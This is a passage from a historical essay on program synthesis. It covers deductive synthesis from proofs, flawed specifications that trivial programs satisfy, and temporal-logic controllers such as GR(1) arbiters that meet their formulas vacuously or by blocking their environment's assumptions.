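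Induction enters the table as an additional assertion, that the program being built already works for every input smaller than the present one. If the proof uses this assertion, a call to the program itself appears in the output column. Take the last element of a nonempty list, which Manna and Waldinger specify as a z such that the list consists of some list y followed by z. If there is only one element, it is the answer. Otherwise the list without its first element is shorter and still nonempty, so by the induction hypothesis the program returns that list's last element, which is also the last element of the whole. The program is:

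last(l) = if tail(l) is empty then head(l) else last(tail(l))

Here head(l) is the first element of the list l and tail(l) is the rest. The proof also has to show that tail(l) is smaller than l, which guarantees that the recursion ends.

Manna and Waldinger described the logic but not how a machine should choose the next step, and in 1978 nobody had implemented it. In *Deductive Synthesis Of The Unification Algorithm*, Manna and Waldinger (1981) applied the logic to a much larger problem, deriving the unification algorithm, which finds the substitutions that the logic itself uses.

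### Proofs that run

The tableau keeps its program in a separate column, whereas in constructive logic the proof itself is the program. Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, named after the logicians Haskell Curry and William Howard, a statement is a type of data and a proof of the statement is a value of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of each. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof of "A or B" is a proof of one of them, labeled to show which. A proof of "there is a y such that φ(y)" is a pair containing a particular y and a proof that it satisfies φ. A proof of ∀x ∃y φ(x, y) is therefore a function that takes x and returns a y together with a proof that φ(x, y) holds.

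Not every proof in ordinary mathematics can be run as a program. For example, a one-line proof shows that for every computer program there is a number that is 1 if the program eventually stops and 0 if it doesn't, because the program either stops or does not. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can compute this number for every program. The one-line proof is not valid in constructive logic, where proving "A or not A" requires showing how to determine which is true. *Fundamentals Of Deductive Program Synthesis* (Manna and Waldinger, 1992) similarly requires its tableau proofs to be "sufficiently constructive" to indicate a method of computation.

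Nuprl, which Robert Constable and colleagues at Cornell University described in a 1986 book, is a system for building constructive proofs and running the programs they contain. Kreitz, in *Derivation of a Fast Integer Square Root Algorithm*, uses it to prove that every natural number n has a whole-number square root, rounded down:

∀n ∃r (r² ≤ n and n < (r + 1)²)

The first proof uses ordinary induction on n. The user names the induction principle, and Nuprl produces two goals. For n = 0, the user supplies 0 as the root, and an automatic procedure checks the arithmetic. For larger n, the user may assume a root r of n − 1, and splits the proof on whether (r + 1)² ≤ n. If so, the user supplies r + 1, and otherwise r. Constructive logic allows this split because a machine can compare two numbers. The automatic procedure again checks the arithmetic.

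Nuprl then extracts a recursive program from the proof. For n = 0, the program returns 0. Otherwise it computes the root r of n − 1 and returns r + 1 or r, depending on the same comparison. If the user represents "there is" as a type of pairs, the program also returns a proof that its result is correct, which isn't needed to compute the root. With a different representation, Nuprl omits this proof during extraction, and the remaining program can be translated into an ordinary language such as Standard ML.

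Coq, a French proof assistant since renamed Rocq, makes the same distinction through its types. Users place data in one class of types and purely logical statements in another, and the extraction method, which Christine Paulin-Mohring developed in the late 1980s, keeps only the first. As in Nuprl, the user directs the proof with commands called tactics, some of which automate long stretches of reasoning. Constructing the proof may take far more work than writing the program.

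### Algorithm schemas and astronomy routines

The tableau and constructive provers started from general laws of logic, so the user or the search had to find each algorithm from scratch. Douglas Smith of the Kestrel Institute in California instead built knowledge about algorithms into his system, KIDS, which he described in 1990. It contained schemas for families of algorithms. A schema is an outline of an algorithm with missing parts, plus the conditions those parts must satisfy for the algorithm to be correct.

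The schema for global search, for example, describes an algorithm that starts with a description of all candidate solutions, repeatedly splits that set, and discards any part that cannot contain a solution. One of Smith's examples was placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Each set of candidates consists of all the ways to complete a partly filled board, and the algorithm splits it by trying each square for the next queen. KIDS used its prover to derive a test for discarding boards, such as those on which two queens already attack each other.

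The first version of such a program was usually correct but slow. The user then pointed to parts of it and chose improvements, such as simplifying an expression or keeping a running record of a value instead of recomputing it. KIDS carried out each operation automatically, although choosing an algorithm still required some interaction. Smith reported dozens of programs derived this way. The user first had to write a theory of the problem area and then decide the order of the steps. The MIT lecture lists Kestrel's later high-performance schedulers among the successes of deductive synthesis.

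Amphion, which researchers at NASA and SRI described in 1994, took most of these decisions away from the user. It wrote programs for planning and analysing space missions by combining existing Fortran routines that calculated the positions of planets, moons and spacecraft. A scientist specified a problem by drawing a diagram using menus. Amphion translated the diagram into a theorem, used an automatic prover called SNARK to prove it, and extracted a program from the proof.

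The scientist didn't have to guide the proof or know the names of the routines, because specialists had already written axioms describing part of the library and some basic astronomy. The programs were also much simpler in form than a sorting routine. They were mainly sequences of calls to routines that already contained the difficult calculations, so the prover didn't need induction. But astronomers still had to ask the right question. To predict where a moon will appear in a photograph, for example, they had to ask for the moon's position when the light left it, not its position when the light arrives.

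According to the MIT lecture, the most commonly cited reason deductive systems did not spread is that they are hard to use. It is not obvious which rule to apply, and some rules require the user to know exactly which condition to split on. A derivation may take very many steps, and each new subject needs new rules. This explanation differs from Wilson's. Users of KIDS or Nuprl had difficulty getting a program at all, but they guided the derivation and could see the program take shape, so they had many chances to notice if it was not the one they wanted.

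### The choice of proof

Different proofs of one theorem can contain very different programs, as with the sorting programs derived in Theorema. In *The Logic of Computer Programming*, Manna and Waldinger compare two ways to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One lists all the divisors of each number and takes the largest that appears in both lists. The other repeatedly replaces the pair with a smaller one and is much more efficient. Both satisfy a specification that only defines the greatest common divisor.

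Kreitz proves his square-root theorem in three ways, which makes the effect easy to measure. The second proof uses a candidate k that starts at 0 and increases until (k + 1)² exceeds n. The third uses an induction principle that derives the result for n from the result for n divided by 4, rounded down. If r is the root of the smaller number, the root of n is either 2r or 2r + 1. To find the root of 10, for example, the program extracted from this proof first finds that the root of 2 is 1, then returns 3 rather than 2 because 3² does not exceed 10.

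| Method of proof | Recursive calls when n is 1,000,000 |
|---|---|
| Induction from n − 1 to n | 1,000,001 |
| Search upwards from 0 | 1,001 |
| Induction from n ÷ 4 to n | 11 |

The theorem is the same in every case. Kreitz got the fast program because he wanted one and chose an induction principle that would produce it. A user who guides a proof can supply preferences missing from the specification, but an automatic prover has only the specification and its search strategy. Kreitz reports that other methods can construct all of these proofs automatically, but a method that stops at the first proof will produce the third only if its search reaches that one first.

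The resulting program may also look unfamiliar. In *The Origin of the Binary-Search Paradigm*, Manna and Waldinger (1985) considered how an automatic system might derive programs that halve an interval at each step. The idea of halving emerged with surprisingly little effort, and the programs were reasonably simple and efficient, but "quite different" from those people would have written informally.

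When part of the specification is missing, the proof can produce an unintended program. Suppose the user who wants the larger of two numbers forgets to require b ≤ z. Replacing z with a in line 2 of the tableau then leaves only a ≤ a, which is true, so the derivation ends without a case split and the program always returns its first input. Similarly, if the square-root theorem did not require n < (r + 1)², the user or an automatic prover could choose r = 0 for every n and finish without induction. A proof of the full specification also proves the weaker one, so leaving out a condition never makes the shortest proof longer and often makes it shorter. When the proof is shorter, a prover that tries short proofs first will find the unwanted program before the intended one.

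An omission doesn't always have this effect. Suppose the user requires a ≤ z and b ≤ z but forgets to require that z equal a or b. The prover can still substitute a and b for z in turn, split into cases as before, and reach the correct program. But if the inputs are natural numbers and the axioms state that a sum is at least as large as either of its parts, the prover can substitute a + b instead, which needs no case split. Adding that true and useful fact about arithmetic then changes the program's result from the larger number to the sum.

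Coq can produce an equally unhelpful result in a single step. One of its tactics completes a goal with the first suitable way of constructing a value. If the goal is a list of numbers with no conditions on its contents, the tactic supplies the empty list. The user can prevent this by stating every condition in the theorem, but Le Goues (2020), in *Lecture Notes*, observes that a complete specification can be as complicated to write as the program.

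## 1976–1988: Doubts that a specification can hold the intent

Missing conditions also turned up in specifications published in books and papers meant to teach programmers to write correct programs. Gerhart and Yelowitz (1976), in *Observations of Fallibility in Applications of Modern Programming Methodologies*, collected a dozen examples of error or confusion from this literature. Four concerned specifications, and the rest concerned programs that their authors had built by a systematic method or proved correct. Gerhart and Yelowitz noticed the errors in their ordinary reading rather than by searching for them, so the list shows that experts, including Gerhart herself, made such errors, but not how common they were.

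The paper is also an appendix to Gerhart's (1976) report for NASA, *Development of a Methodology for Classifying Software Errors*. Gerhart had first considered studying errors by planting them in simple programs, but the planted errors were silly, easy to catch, and less interesting than the ones people made unprompted.

### Specifications that trivial programs satisfy

One of the faulty formulas describes a test for prime numbers. The program receives a number A of at least 2, and should set J to 0 if A is prime and to 1 if it is not. The output must satisfy:

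(J = 0 → no k with 2 ≤ k < A divides A) and (J = 1 → I divides A)

Here I is a variable that holds the divisor the program is trying. Gerhart and Yelowitz list several programs that satisfy the formula without testing anything, including these three:

| Program | Result | Why it satisfies the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Set J to 2 | Neither answer | Neither condition applies |
| Set I and J to 1 | Every number counts as not prime | 1 divides every number |
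| Set J to 0 and A to 1 | Every number counts as prime | After the change, there is no k to check |

James King used this example in his 1969 thesis to show the power of a mechanical verifier, a program that proves other programs correct. Gerhart and Yelowitz point out that the proof never needs the assumption that A is at least 2. Someone proving the program correct by hand would probably have noticed this and become suspicious, but it is easy to miss in a machine's proof that nobody inspects closely.

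A common specification for searching a table has a similar gap. It requires the program either to return a position where the table contains the key or to finish with a table that doesn't contain the key. A program can satisfy this by writing the key into the first position and reporting that it found the key there, or by setting the table's length to zero.

These gaps did no damage in the original examples because the authors already had sensible programs, and a good program still satisfies a formula that is too weak. A synthesizer given the same formula has no such program to start from, and "set J to 2" is one of the shortest programs it could try.

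Some authors also had an excuse for leaving conditions out of their specifications. A proof that a sorting program produces an ordered list may leave the permutation condition (that the output has the same elements as the input) for separate treatment, because a reader can see that the program only swaps elements. A specification for searching a table may omit the condition that the table stays unchanged, because any programmer would infer it from the word "searching". Gerhart and Yelowitz accept such omissions if the author mentions them.

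Gerhart's own doctoral thesis contained a specification error. The thesis included a proof that a program generates magic squares, which are N-by-N grids of numbers whose rows, columns and main diagonals all have the same sum. The specification did not require the grid to contain each whole number from 1 to N² once, so a grid of zeros satisfies it. The proof needed difficult number theory, and Gerhart had become so absorbed in it that she forgot this condition. She and Yelowitz later heard of a professor who set the same problem, with the same omission, as a programming assignment. One student handed in a program that filled the grid with zeros. The professor was furious, but could not deny that the program met the requirements.

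Gerhart and Yelowitz recommend testing specifications much as programmers test programs. Their "absurd program test" is to look for the shortest program that satisfies the specification, without starting from a solution in mind. If that program is obviously not what the user wants, the specification is inadequate. A synthesizer that tries short programs first performs this test automatically, and the absurd program it returns may help the user see which condition is missing. But the test misses the problem if the shortest program is acceptable and some longer ones that satisfy the specification are not.

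### Naur's text formatter

The most thoroughly examined problem on the list comes from a 1969 paper by the computer scientist Peter Naur. A program must arrange a text into lines, given words separated by blanks or new-line characters. It may break a line only where the input has a blank or a new line, it must fill each line as far as possible, and no line may exceed a maximum length called MAXPOS.

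A program that prints nothing satisfies these three rules as literally written, since it never breaks a line in the wrong place or produces one that is too long. Only the word "convert" implies that the words must appear in the output.

Naur published a program together with a proof that it met the requirements. In 1971 Ralph London corrected one error and proved several properties of the corrected version. The program assembles each word in a buffer before printing it, but London's version stops as soon as the input runs out, even if the last word is still in the buffer. Gerhart and Yelowitz observe that London had proved the printed words correct, but not that the program printed every word in the input. They blame the loosely stated requirements.

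John Goodenough and Gerhart found seven errors in Naur's program, some of them serious, and wrote a longer and more careful specification. They eventually concluded that nobody could state the whole problem in English without some ambiguity or excessive length. Bertrand Meyer's *On Formalism in Specifications* (1985) used their specification to show what can go wrong even in careful prose. (He is not the Albert Meyer who studied the cost of deciding sentences in Büchi's logic.) His "seven sins of the specifier" include silence, ambiguity, contradiction, and overspecification, which means describing features of a solution instead of the problem. Meyer treats "remorse", a restriction added long after the definition it affects, as a kind of noise. *On formalism in specifications* (2016), a blog post about the article, argues that by his own definitions remorse is a separate sin, and so counts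 eight.

One ambiguity concerns the rule "As many words as possible should be placed on each line". Notkin (1999), in the lecture notes *CSE503*, asks how a program should format "Who What When" if MAXPOS is 10. The three words take 13 characters with blanks, so they need two lines. "Who What" takes 8 and "What When" takes 9, so "What" fits on either line, but only one line can hold two words. Most programmers would fill the first line before starting the second, but the rule doesn't require this.

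Anyone writing the rule as a formula has to decide what the rule means. A formula that asks for the smallest number of lines permits both layouts. Another formula might require that the first word on each line be too long to fit on the line above, which permits only "Who What" followed by "When". Either formula could match what the user wants.

Another fault is an example of silence. If a word is longer than MAXPOS, the program must stop and set the variable Alarm to true. Notkin notes that the specification doesn't give the value of Alarm in any other situation. A program may therefore format a text perfectly and still set Alarm to true. If another program discards the output whenever Alarm is true, the user gets nothing. A human programmer would fill this gap without thinking, because an alarm that is always on is useless.

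### Relying on the listener

Meyer's remedy was mathematical notation. Other researchers thought the problem was expecting a complete description at all. In *Informality in Program Specifications* (1978), Robert Balzer, Neil Goldman and David Wile argued that people naturally give partial descriptions and rely on the listener to complete them from context. They wanted software to complete descriptions the same way, and built a prototype called SAFE that turned a few short informal descriptions into formal specifications.

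One of Notkin's examples of a bad specification is a note left for the janitor on a whiteboard: "Erase board and clean floor." A janitor who erased the board before reading to the end would lose the instruction about the floor. Nobody thinks of adding "read the whole note first", because people do that anyway.

In *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, Swartout and Balzer (1982) argued against the view that programmers should finish the specification before they start building. First, the available technology may force a change to the specification. For example, a programmer who stores a stack (a list where the last item added is the first removed) in a fixed-size array has to limit its depth, even if the specification set no limit. Second, building may suggest improvements. A programmer who uses an existing pattern-matching routine for an editor's search command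 may find that it supports wild cards (symbols that stand for any text), and the user may then decide to include them.

In a real mission-critical project described in Notkin's lectures, the implementation settled a question that the specification had left open. The system had to send each message over three physical channels, and the receiver had to accept it by a two-out-of-three vote. The specification did not state whether the receiver should accept a message as soon as two copies agreed or wait for the third. The programmers made the receiver check the channels in turn and accept the message if two copies agreed and the third channel timed out, so the system's behaviour depended on a time limit that the requirement did not mention.

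In a 1988 article, Charles Rich and Richard Waters of MIT's Programmer's Apprentice project attacked what they called the "cocktail party" description of automatic programming. In this description, quoted in Aalto University's *Automated Software Engineering*, a user who knows nothing about programming writes a brief requirement, a system that knows only about programming produces an efficient program, and "There will be no more programming."

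Rich and Waters (1992) set out the argument at greater length in *Approaches to Automatic Programming*. The imagined system exploits every freedom the requirement leaves it to make the program efficient, so the user has to write a requirement complete enough that any program satisfying it would be acceptable. People sometimes defend this idea by comparing requirements to contracts, but Rich and Waters reply that contracts work only when both parties make a good-faith effort. Without good faith, each side can cheat while keeping to the letter of the contract.

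Rich and Waters use a cash machine as their example. It is easy to write that the customer inserts a card, enters a password, chooses an account and an amount, and receives the money. This description omits the screens, how quickly the machine must respond, how the bank protects stored passwords from its own staff, and what happens if the connection fails. The user also wants code that is easy to read and change, at a reasonable cost, and these wishes have to be traded off against each other. Rich and Waters saw "no practical limit" to what a user must specify to pin down a potential adversary.

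They concluded that an automatic programming system should satisfy the spirit of a requirement by making reasonable assumptions about whatever the user left out, instead of doing the minimum the text requires. It needs to know about banking as well as programming to do this. It should also explain its assumptions so the user can correct them.

Rich and Waters made a complaint close to Wilson's, but they were criticizing an idealized future system and did not report that users had abandoned an existing one. Their argument also favoured their own project, which aimed to assist programmers rather than replace them.

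### The case for formulas

Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist and leading advocate of mathematical methods in programming, rejected the idea that machines should accept instructions in ordinary language. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, a note from the late 1970s, he argued that formal notation rules out nonsense that people can hardly avoid in their native language. The rules for manipulating a formula are few and simple, so violations are easier to see. He also doubted that ordinary language would save work, since whoever receives an imprecise request must do more to interpret it.

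Meyer's case for formal notation depends more on the act of writing a specification. In a passage quoted in *On formalism in specifications*, he wrote that formal notations lead the specifier to raise questions that "might have remained unasked". He still wanted readers to have a short description in ordinary language, with the formula to settle fine points. In *The Formal Picnic approach to requirements* (2018), Meyer recommends working briefly in mathematics and then returning to natural language.

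Berry and Wing (1984) observed that programmers had produced good software both by writing a specification first and by building a prototype first. They suggested that both methods succeed mainly because the final implementation is then the second time somebody has thought carefully about the problem. If so, part of the benefit of writing a specification may not depend on the notation, and a synthesizer that writes the program itself might remove some of that benefit unless the user examines the result and revises the specification.

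The prime-number formula also shows a limit to Meyer's argument. Its notation was precise, but that did not prompt anyone to ask whether J could be 2. People writing a formula have to define their terms, but they can still leave out a condition without noticing. Writing formulas therefore helps much more with some of Meyer's sins, such as wishful thinking (his name for a requirement that nobody can realistically check), than with others.

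| Fault in the prose | Effect of writing a formula | What a literal synthesizer does |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The writer has to choose one meaning | Follows that choice |
| Wishful thinking, such as "easy to read" | The writer has to define the requirement or drop it | Meets the definition, or ignores the wish |
| Contradictory demands on the output | A proof may reveal the conflict | Finds no program |
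| Silence | The formula may be just as silent | May do anything on the missing point |

### Difficult or impossible

The faults in these examples show that completing a specification is difficult, not that it is impossible. Gerhart and Yelowitz repair the prime-number formula by requiring that J be 0 or 1, that A keep its original value, and that some k from 2 to A − 1 divide A whenever J is 1. The repaired formula determines the answer for every A. Small mathematical problems often allow such a complete specification of the answer, but a user who also cares about speed or readability would have to specify those too.

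Gerhart and Yelowitz note that checking a formal specification against the idea behind it must remain informal, even in principle, because only the specification is a mathematical object. They corresponded with Derek Oppen about whether a formula of his faithfully expressed "reverse a list", but did not settle the question. A specification may therefore be complete without anyone being able to prove that it is.

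The argument from intertwining is that some requirements become known only during implementation. Once the programmer has built the stack and chosen its maximum depth, somebody can add that limit to the specification, but the user could not have known the right limit beforehand. A synthesizer that hides the construction also hides the discoveries a programmer makes along the way. A fast synthesizer can partly make up for this by letting the user try a program, change the specification and run the synthesizer again, but that doesn't help a user who submits a requirement only once.

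Rich and Waters come closest to claiming that completing a specification is impossible. Their questions about the cash machine show that the list of requirements is very long, but not that it is endless. Readability and the balance between cost and quality are harder to specify, because users may be unable to say what they would accept until they see the alternatives. The claim that there is no practical limit to the requirements assumes a potential adversary, but a synthesizer does not search for the most harmful program that a formula allows. As with Russell's optimizers, the danger increases when the synthesizer also optimizes the program for speed or size.

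A specification can also be adequate without being complete. If the user is happy with either layout of "Who What When", a formula that permits both is adequate, unless it also permits a program that drops one of the words.

A machine that acted in good faith could cope with gaps like the one about Alarm, but the deductive systems of the time had only the axioms and rules that people had given them. Even a system with much more knowledge could guess wrong. A bank's customers might want a cash machine to return the card after three wrong passwords, while its security staff want the machine to keep it. A synthesis system that chooses between these without telling the user makes a decision that the bank should make.

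## 1989–2021: Controllers from temporal logic, and how they satisfy it by breaking its assumptions

A cash machine is a reactive system, like the lift circuits of Church's problem, and much of what a bank wants from it concerns order and timing. For example, it must never pay out before checking the password, and after each customer it must eventually be ready for the next. Büchi's logic can express such requirements, but the computation needed to synthesize a system from them can outgrow any fixed tower of exponentials. In 1977 the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL), a more restricted language for describing programs, which became the usual starting point for synthesizing reactive systems.

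### "Always" and "eventually"

An LTL formula is true or false of a whole stream of ticks. It combines statements about a single tick, such as "client 1 is making a request", with operators that refer to later ticks.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X p | p holds at the next tick |
| F p | p holds now or at some later tick ("eventually") |
| G p | p holds now and at every later tick ("always") |
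| p U q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every tick before that |

The combination GF p means that at every tick, p holds either then or later. In other words, p holds infinitely often.

The standard example is the two-client arbiter. Its inputs are the requests r₁ and r₂, and its outputs are the grants g₁ and g₂. The specification has three parts:

G(r₁ → F g₁) ∧ G(r₂ → F g₂) ∧ G ¬(g₁ ∧ g₂)

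The first two parts require the arbiter to grant every request eventually, and the third forbids it from granting both clients access at once. The third is a safety property, so any violation occurs at a definite tick. The other two are liveness properties. However long a client has waited, its grant may still come, so an observer can never identify a tick at which the arbiter broke the rule.

### The cost of the full language

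Two early attempts at synthesis from temporal logic looked for any stream that made the formula true. A stream in which neither client ever makes a request satisfies the arbiter's formula, but an arbiter cannot stop its clients from making requests. In 1989 Pnueli and Roni Rosner corrected this by treating the environment as an opponent, as in Church's game.

Their method converts the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, which can have several possible next states for the same input, and then into a deterministic one, which has only one. Each conversion can increase the size exponentially. If each turned size n into 2^n, a formula of size 5 would produce about 4.3 billion states, and a formula of size 10 would produce a 309-digit number of states. This growth is still discouraging, though far better than a tower of exponentials of unlimited height.

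No method can avoid this complexity in general. *Reactive Synthesis* attributes this to some short LTL formulas whose only solutions are very large machines. The same notes question the usual comparison with verification, which seems much easier. The complexity of verification is measured against an input that includes the existing machine, while that of synthesis is measured against the formula alone.

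The result had a lasting effect on the method's reputation. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues wrote in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (2011) that people came to regard synthesis as "hopelessly intractable", and that this "discouraged many practitioners from ever attempting to use it" for systems of any size. They were introducing a method that needed less computation, so they had a reason to stress how much the old one needed. Still, they blame the amount of computation for keeping practitioners away, whereas Wilson blames the programs that synthesizers returned.

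### GR(1) and the bus arbiter

The cheaper method came from Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar in 2006. They restricted specifications to a form called generalized reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1):

(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ)

The left side lists assumptions about what the environment will do infinitely often, and the right side lists guarantees, which the system must fulfil infinitely often if the assumptions hold. On a communication bus, for example, an assumption might be that devices keep signalling that they are ready, since a device that never did so could block the bus for ever. The user also writes safety rules that limit the moves the environment and the system may make from one tick to the next.

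"Grant every request eventually" does not have this form, but we can express it this way by giving the arbiter a memory bit for each client, which is 1 while the client has a request outstanding and 0 otherwise. The arbiter grants every request eventually exactly when every client's bit is 0 infinitely often. Many other LTL requirements also fit the form if the user supplies a small automaton that tracks the relevant history. The synthesizer can then skip the two computationally demanding conversions.

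Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues show that solving the resulting game takes a number of steps proportional to m · n · N², where N is the number of states. Each step handles a whole set of states at once, using a compact data structure called a binary decision diagram. The two-client arbiter has two inputs, two outputs and two memory bits, so it has 64 states. With two guarantees and no assumptions, the bound is about 8,000 steps, up to a constant factor. Each additional bit doubles N and quadruples the bound, so the bound is still exponential in the number of bits, but no longer doubly exponential.

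Earlier researchers had tried their methods only on toy examples such as lift controllers and traffic lights. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues applied synthesis to two small industrial designs, a buffer that IBM used as a tutorial and the arbiter for a bus in AMBA, an open standard for communication between the parts of a chip. They call the arbiter's specification realistic and "of modest size", and report that both specifications were compact, easy to read and relatively efficient to synthesize.

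The method can scale poorly when a specification combines many small automata, because N is the product of their sizes and can grow exponentially. The form also allows only one implication, so a user cannot require several separate conditions of the kind "if this happens infinitely often, then so does that".

### Grants that nobody asked for

A two-state machine satisfies the three-part arbiter formula without reading the requests. It grants access to client 1 on one tick and client 2 on the next, alternating forever, so it never grants both at once, and any client that makes a request gets a grant within two ticks.

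Researchers who check existing designs had already found a way to detect this. They replace part of the formula with something that makes the formula stronger, then test whether the design still satisfies it. If it does, that part did not affect the result, and the design satisfies the original formula vacuously. For the arbiter, replacing r₁ with "true" turns the first requirement into GF g₁, which requires that client 1 get infinitely many grants whether it asks or not. The alternating machine satisfies this, but an arbiter that grants access only on request does not, because client 1 might stop asking.

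In 1997, researchers at IBM's laboratory in Haifa reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously when they first checked a new hardware design. Human engineers made those designs, and a synthesizer is likely to do worse because it has no sensible design to start from.

Vacuity is only a warning sign, though. Granting access that nobody requested may be harmless on a hardware bus but not at a locked door, so no test based only on the formula and the machine can determine whether the user would be satisfied.

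The obvious repair is a rule against unnecessary grants, which is easy to write for two clients. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) warn that listing every situation in which the system should do nothing is tedious and error-prone in larger cases. They add that a user who has to specify the exact behaviour in every situation might as well write the program.

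In 2009, Roderick Bloem, Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger and Barbara Jobstmann proposed instead to give the synthesizer a ranking of the programs that satisfy the formula. The user assigns penalties to undesirable events, such as a grant to a client that didn't request it, and the synthesizer minimizes the long-run average penalty per tick. If nobody makes a request, the alternating arbiter incurs a penalty on every tick for an unnecessary grant, while an arbiter that grants only on request incurs none.

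This works only if the user has thought of the fault and can assign it a numerical penalty. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues doubt that a single number can express how desirable a system is, and point out that the method optimizes for the worst environment, which the system may never encounter. A long-run average is also unaffected by anything that happens only finitely often. An arbiter that makes a million unnecessary grants before behaving well has the same average as one that behaves well from the start.

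#### Looking for less vacuous systems

In *Synthesizing Non Vacuous Systems* (2017), Bloem, Chockler and colleagues tried to spare the user this work by making the synthesizer avoid vacuity itself. Their tool builds on bounded synthesis, which fixes the machine's number of states, then uses a constraint solver (a program that finds values that make a formula true) to choose the machine's outputs and transitions. If there is no solution, bounded synthesis adds a state and tries again.

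The new tool also requires each part of the specification to matter in at least one possible run. For the arbiter, there must be a run in which client 1 eventually stops receiving grants, and another in which client 2 does. Even a user who understood the problem could not have added this requirement to the LTL formula, because an LTL formula applies to every run separately and cannot require that a certain kind of run exists.

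The condition rules out the alternating arbiter. But the tool could next produce a machine that, if nobody makes a request, grants access to client 2 forever. This machine stops serving client 1, and it stops serving client 2 once client 1 asks, so it passes the test. The researchers therefore also compare systems. One system is less vacuous than another if it shows that the parts of the specification matter on every input stream where the other system shows this, and on at least one more. The tool can keep searching for a less vacuous system until it finds none within the permitted number of states.

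To test whether this brought them closer to what a user would want, the researchers took three complete arbiter specifications and removed some of the conditions. Each time, the tool eventually produced a system that satisfied the original specification, including the removed conditions. This took one round of improvement for one arbiter, three for another and four for the last. The result is encouraging, but three small arbiters are a narrow test, and the researchers say success is not guaranteed in general. They had no real users to ask, because nobody in industry was writing specifications for this purpose.

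By 2021 the same group had also shown that the search for the least vacuous system may have no end. Suppose the requirement is that if a client keeps requesting for ever, it eventually gets a grant:

G r → F g

No finite number of requests shows that the client will keep requesting forever, so the system has to grant access at some point. Suppose it does so after 10 uninterrupted requests. A system that waits for 11 is less vacuous, because it also withholds the grant from a client that stops after 10. One that waits for 12 is less vacuous still, and since the wait can always be extended, no system is the least vacuous. Each extension needs more states, so limiting the number of states does produce a least vacuous system. But that system is the slowest arbiter that fits within the limit, and a user who wrote "eventually" probably hoped for a fast one.

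#### Formulas that are vacuous in themselves

It is also possible to check a formula before any system exists. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues (2008), in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, call a formula inherently vacuous if every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. They give this example:

G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant)

Together, the two halves require infinitely many grants whether or not the system is busy, although they look like separate rules for a busy and an idle system. An engineer is unlikely to write this formula on one line, but two engineers might write its halves on different pages. Fisman and colleagues wanted such checks partly because critics often said that synthesis only shifts the difficulty from writing correct implementations to writing correct specifications.

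In *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications* (2020), Maoz and Shalom developed similar checks for GR(1) and applied them to benchmark specifications from the literature. They found that vacuity was common and removing the vacuous parts could significantly shorten synthesis. Their tool also identifies a "vacuity core", which helps the user find the cause of the vacuity.

Removing a vacuous part of this kind doesn't change what the specification means, so the part doesn't allow any unwanted programs. It still matters because the writer presumably expected it to make a difference. The check also misses the alternating arbiter. The three-part formula is not inherently vacuous, because some arbiters satisfy it non-vacuously, but the synthesizer may still return an arbiter that satisfies it vacuously.

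### The robot in the doorway

Dividing a specification into assumptions and guarantees makes another kind of failure possible. A formula of the form "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold" is true whenever an assumption is false. A system can therefore satisfy its specification by forcing the environment to violate the assumptions. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues compare this to a football coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured, and then injures one of the players.

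Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015), in *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans*, give the example of a robot that has to pass through a door it does not control. We can turn this into a very small game. A robot collects parcels in one room and delivers them to the next. At each tick, the environment decides whether the door is open, and then the robot moves. Between deliveries, the robot stands either clear of the door or in the doorway. The rules are:

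- The robot may stay where it is or move between the two places.
- If it is standing clear and the door opens, it may go through, deliver a parcel and return to the same spot, all within one tick.
- The door opens inwards, so it cannot open while the robot is standing in the doorway.

The assumption is that the door opens infinitely often, and the guarantee is that the robot makes infinitely many deliveries:

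GF open → GF delivery

The assumption is necessary because no robot could make deliveries through a door that stayed closed forever. But two very different robots both satisfy the formula.

| What the robot does | Does the door keep opening? | Does it keep delivering? | Is the formula true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits clear of the door and goes through when it opens | If the environment allows it | Yes, if the door keeps opening | Yes |
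| Parks in the doorway for ever | No | No | Yes |
| Stands clear but never goes through | If the environment allows it | No | Not if the door keeps opening |

The robot in the second row never delivers anything. It also prevents the door from opening, so the specification does not require it to deliver. The third robot is no less useful than the second, but it violates the specification because it leaves the door free to open.

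#### How the algorithm finds this solution

The GR(1) algorithm computes the positions from which the system can win. With one assumption and one guarantee, the formula for the winning positions is:

νZ μY νX Pre((delivery ∧ Z) ∨ Y ∨ (¬open ∧ X))

Here ν means "start with all positions and remove those that fail, until nothing changes", and μ means "start with none and add those that succeed, until nothing changes". The expression in brackets describes acceptable moves, and Pre gives the positions from which the robot can always make an acceptable move, whatever the environment does. A move is acceptable if it does one of three things:

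1. It makes a delivery and ends in Z, so the robot can go on to make another.
2. It ends in Y, the set of positions already known to be closer to a delivery.
3. It ends in X, a set of waiting positions, while the door stays closed.

Suppose Z and X both contain the positions "clear" and "doorway", and Y is empty. If the robot is clear of the door, it can make a delivery when the door opens and wait where it is when the door stays closed. If the robot is in the doorway, the door has to stay closed, so the robot can wait there too. Neither position fails, so the algorithm stops and marks both as winning.

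That answer is correct, since even a robot in the doorway can step back and start making deliveries. But the algorithm also counts staying in the doorway as a form of waiting. Ehlers and colleagues explain that the inner loop does not distinguish between waiting for something the environment can still do and preventing the environment from doing it. When the algorithm then builds a controller, nothing in the calculation favours stepping back over staying put.

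With more assumptions and guarantees, the algorithm repeats the calculation for each guarantee and lets the system wait on any one assumption at a time. The controller then pursues the guarantees in rotation. To avoid looping without fulfilling the next guarantee, it chooses moves that the algorithm found early, because those usually lead there soonest.

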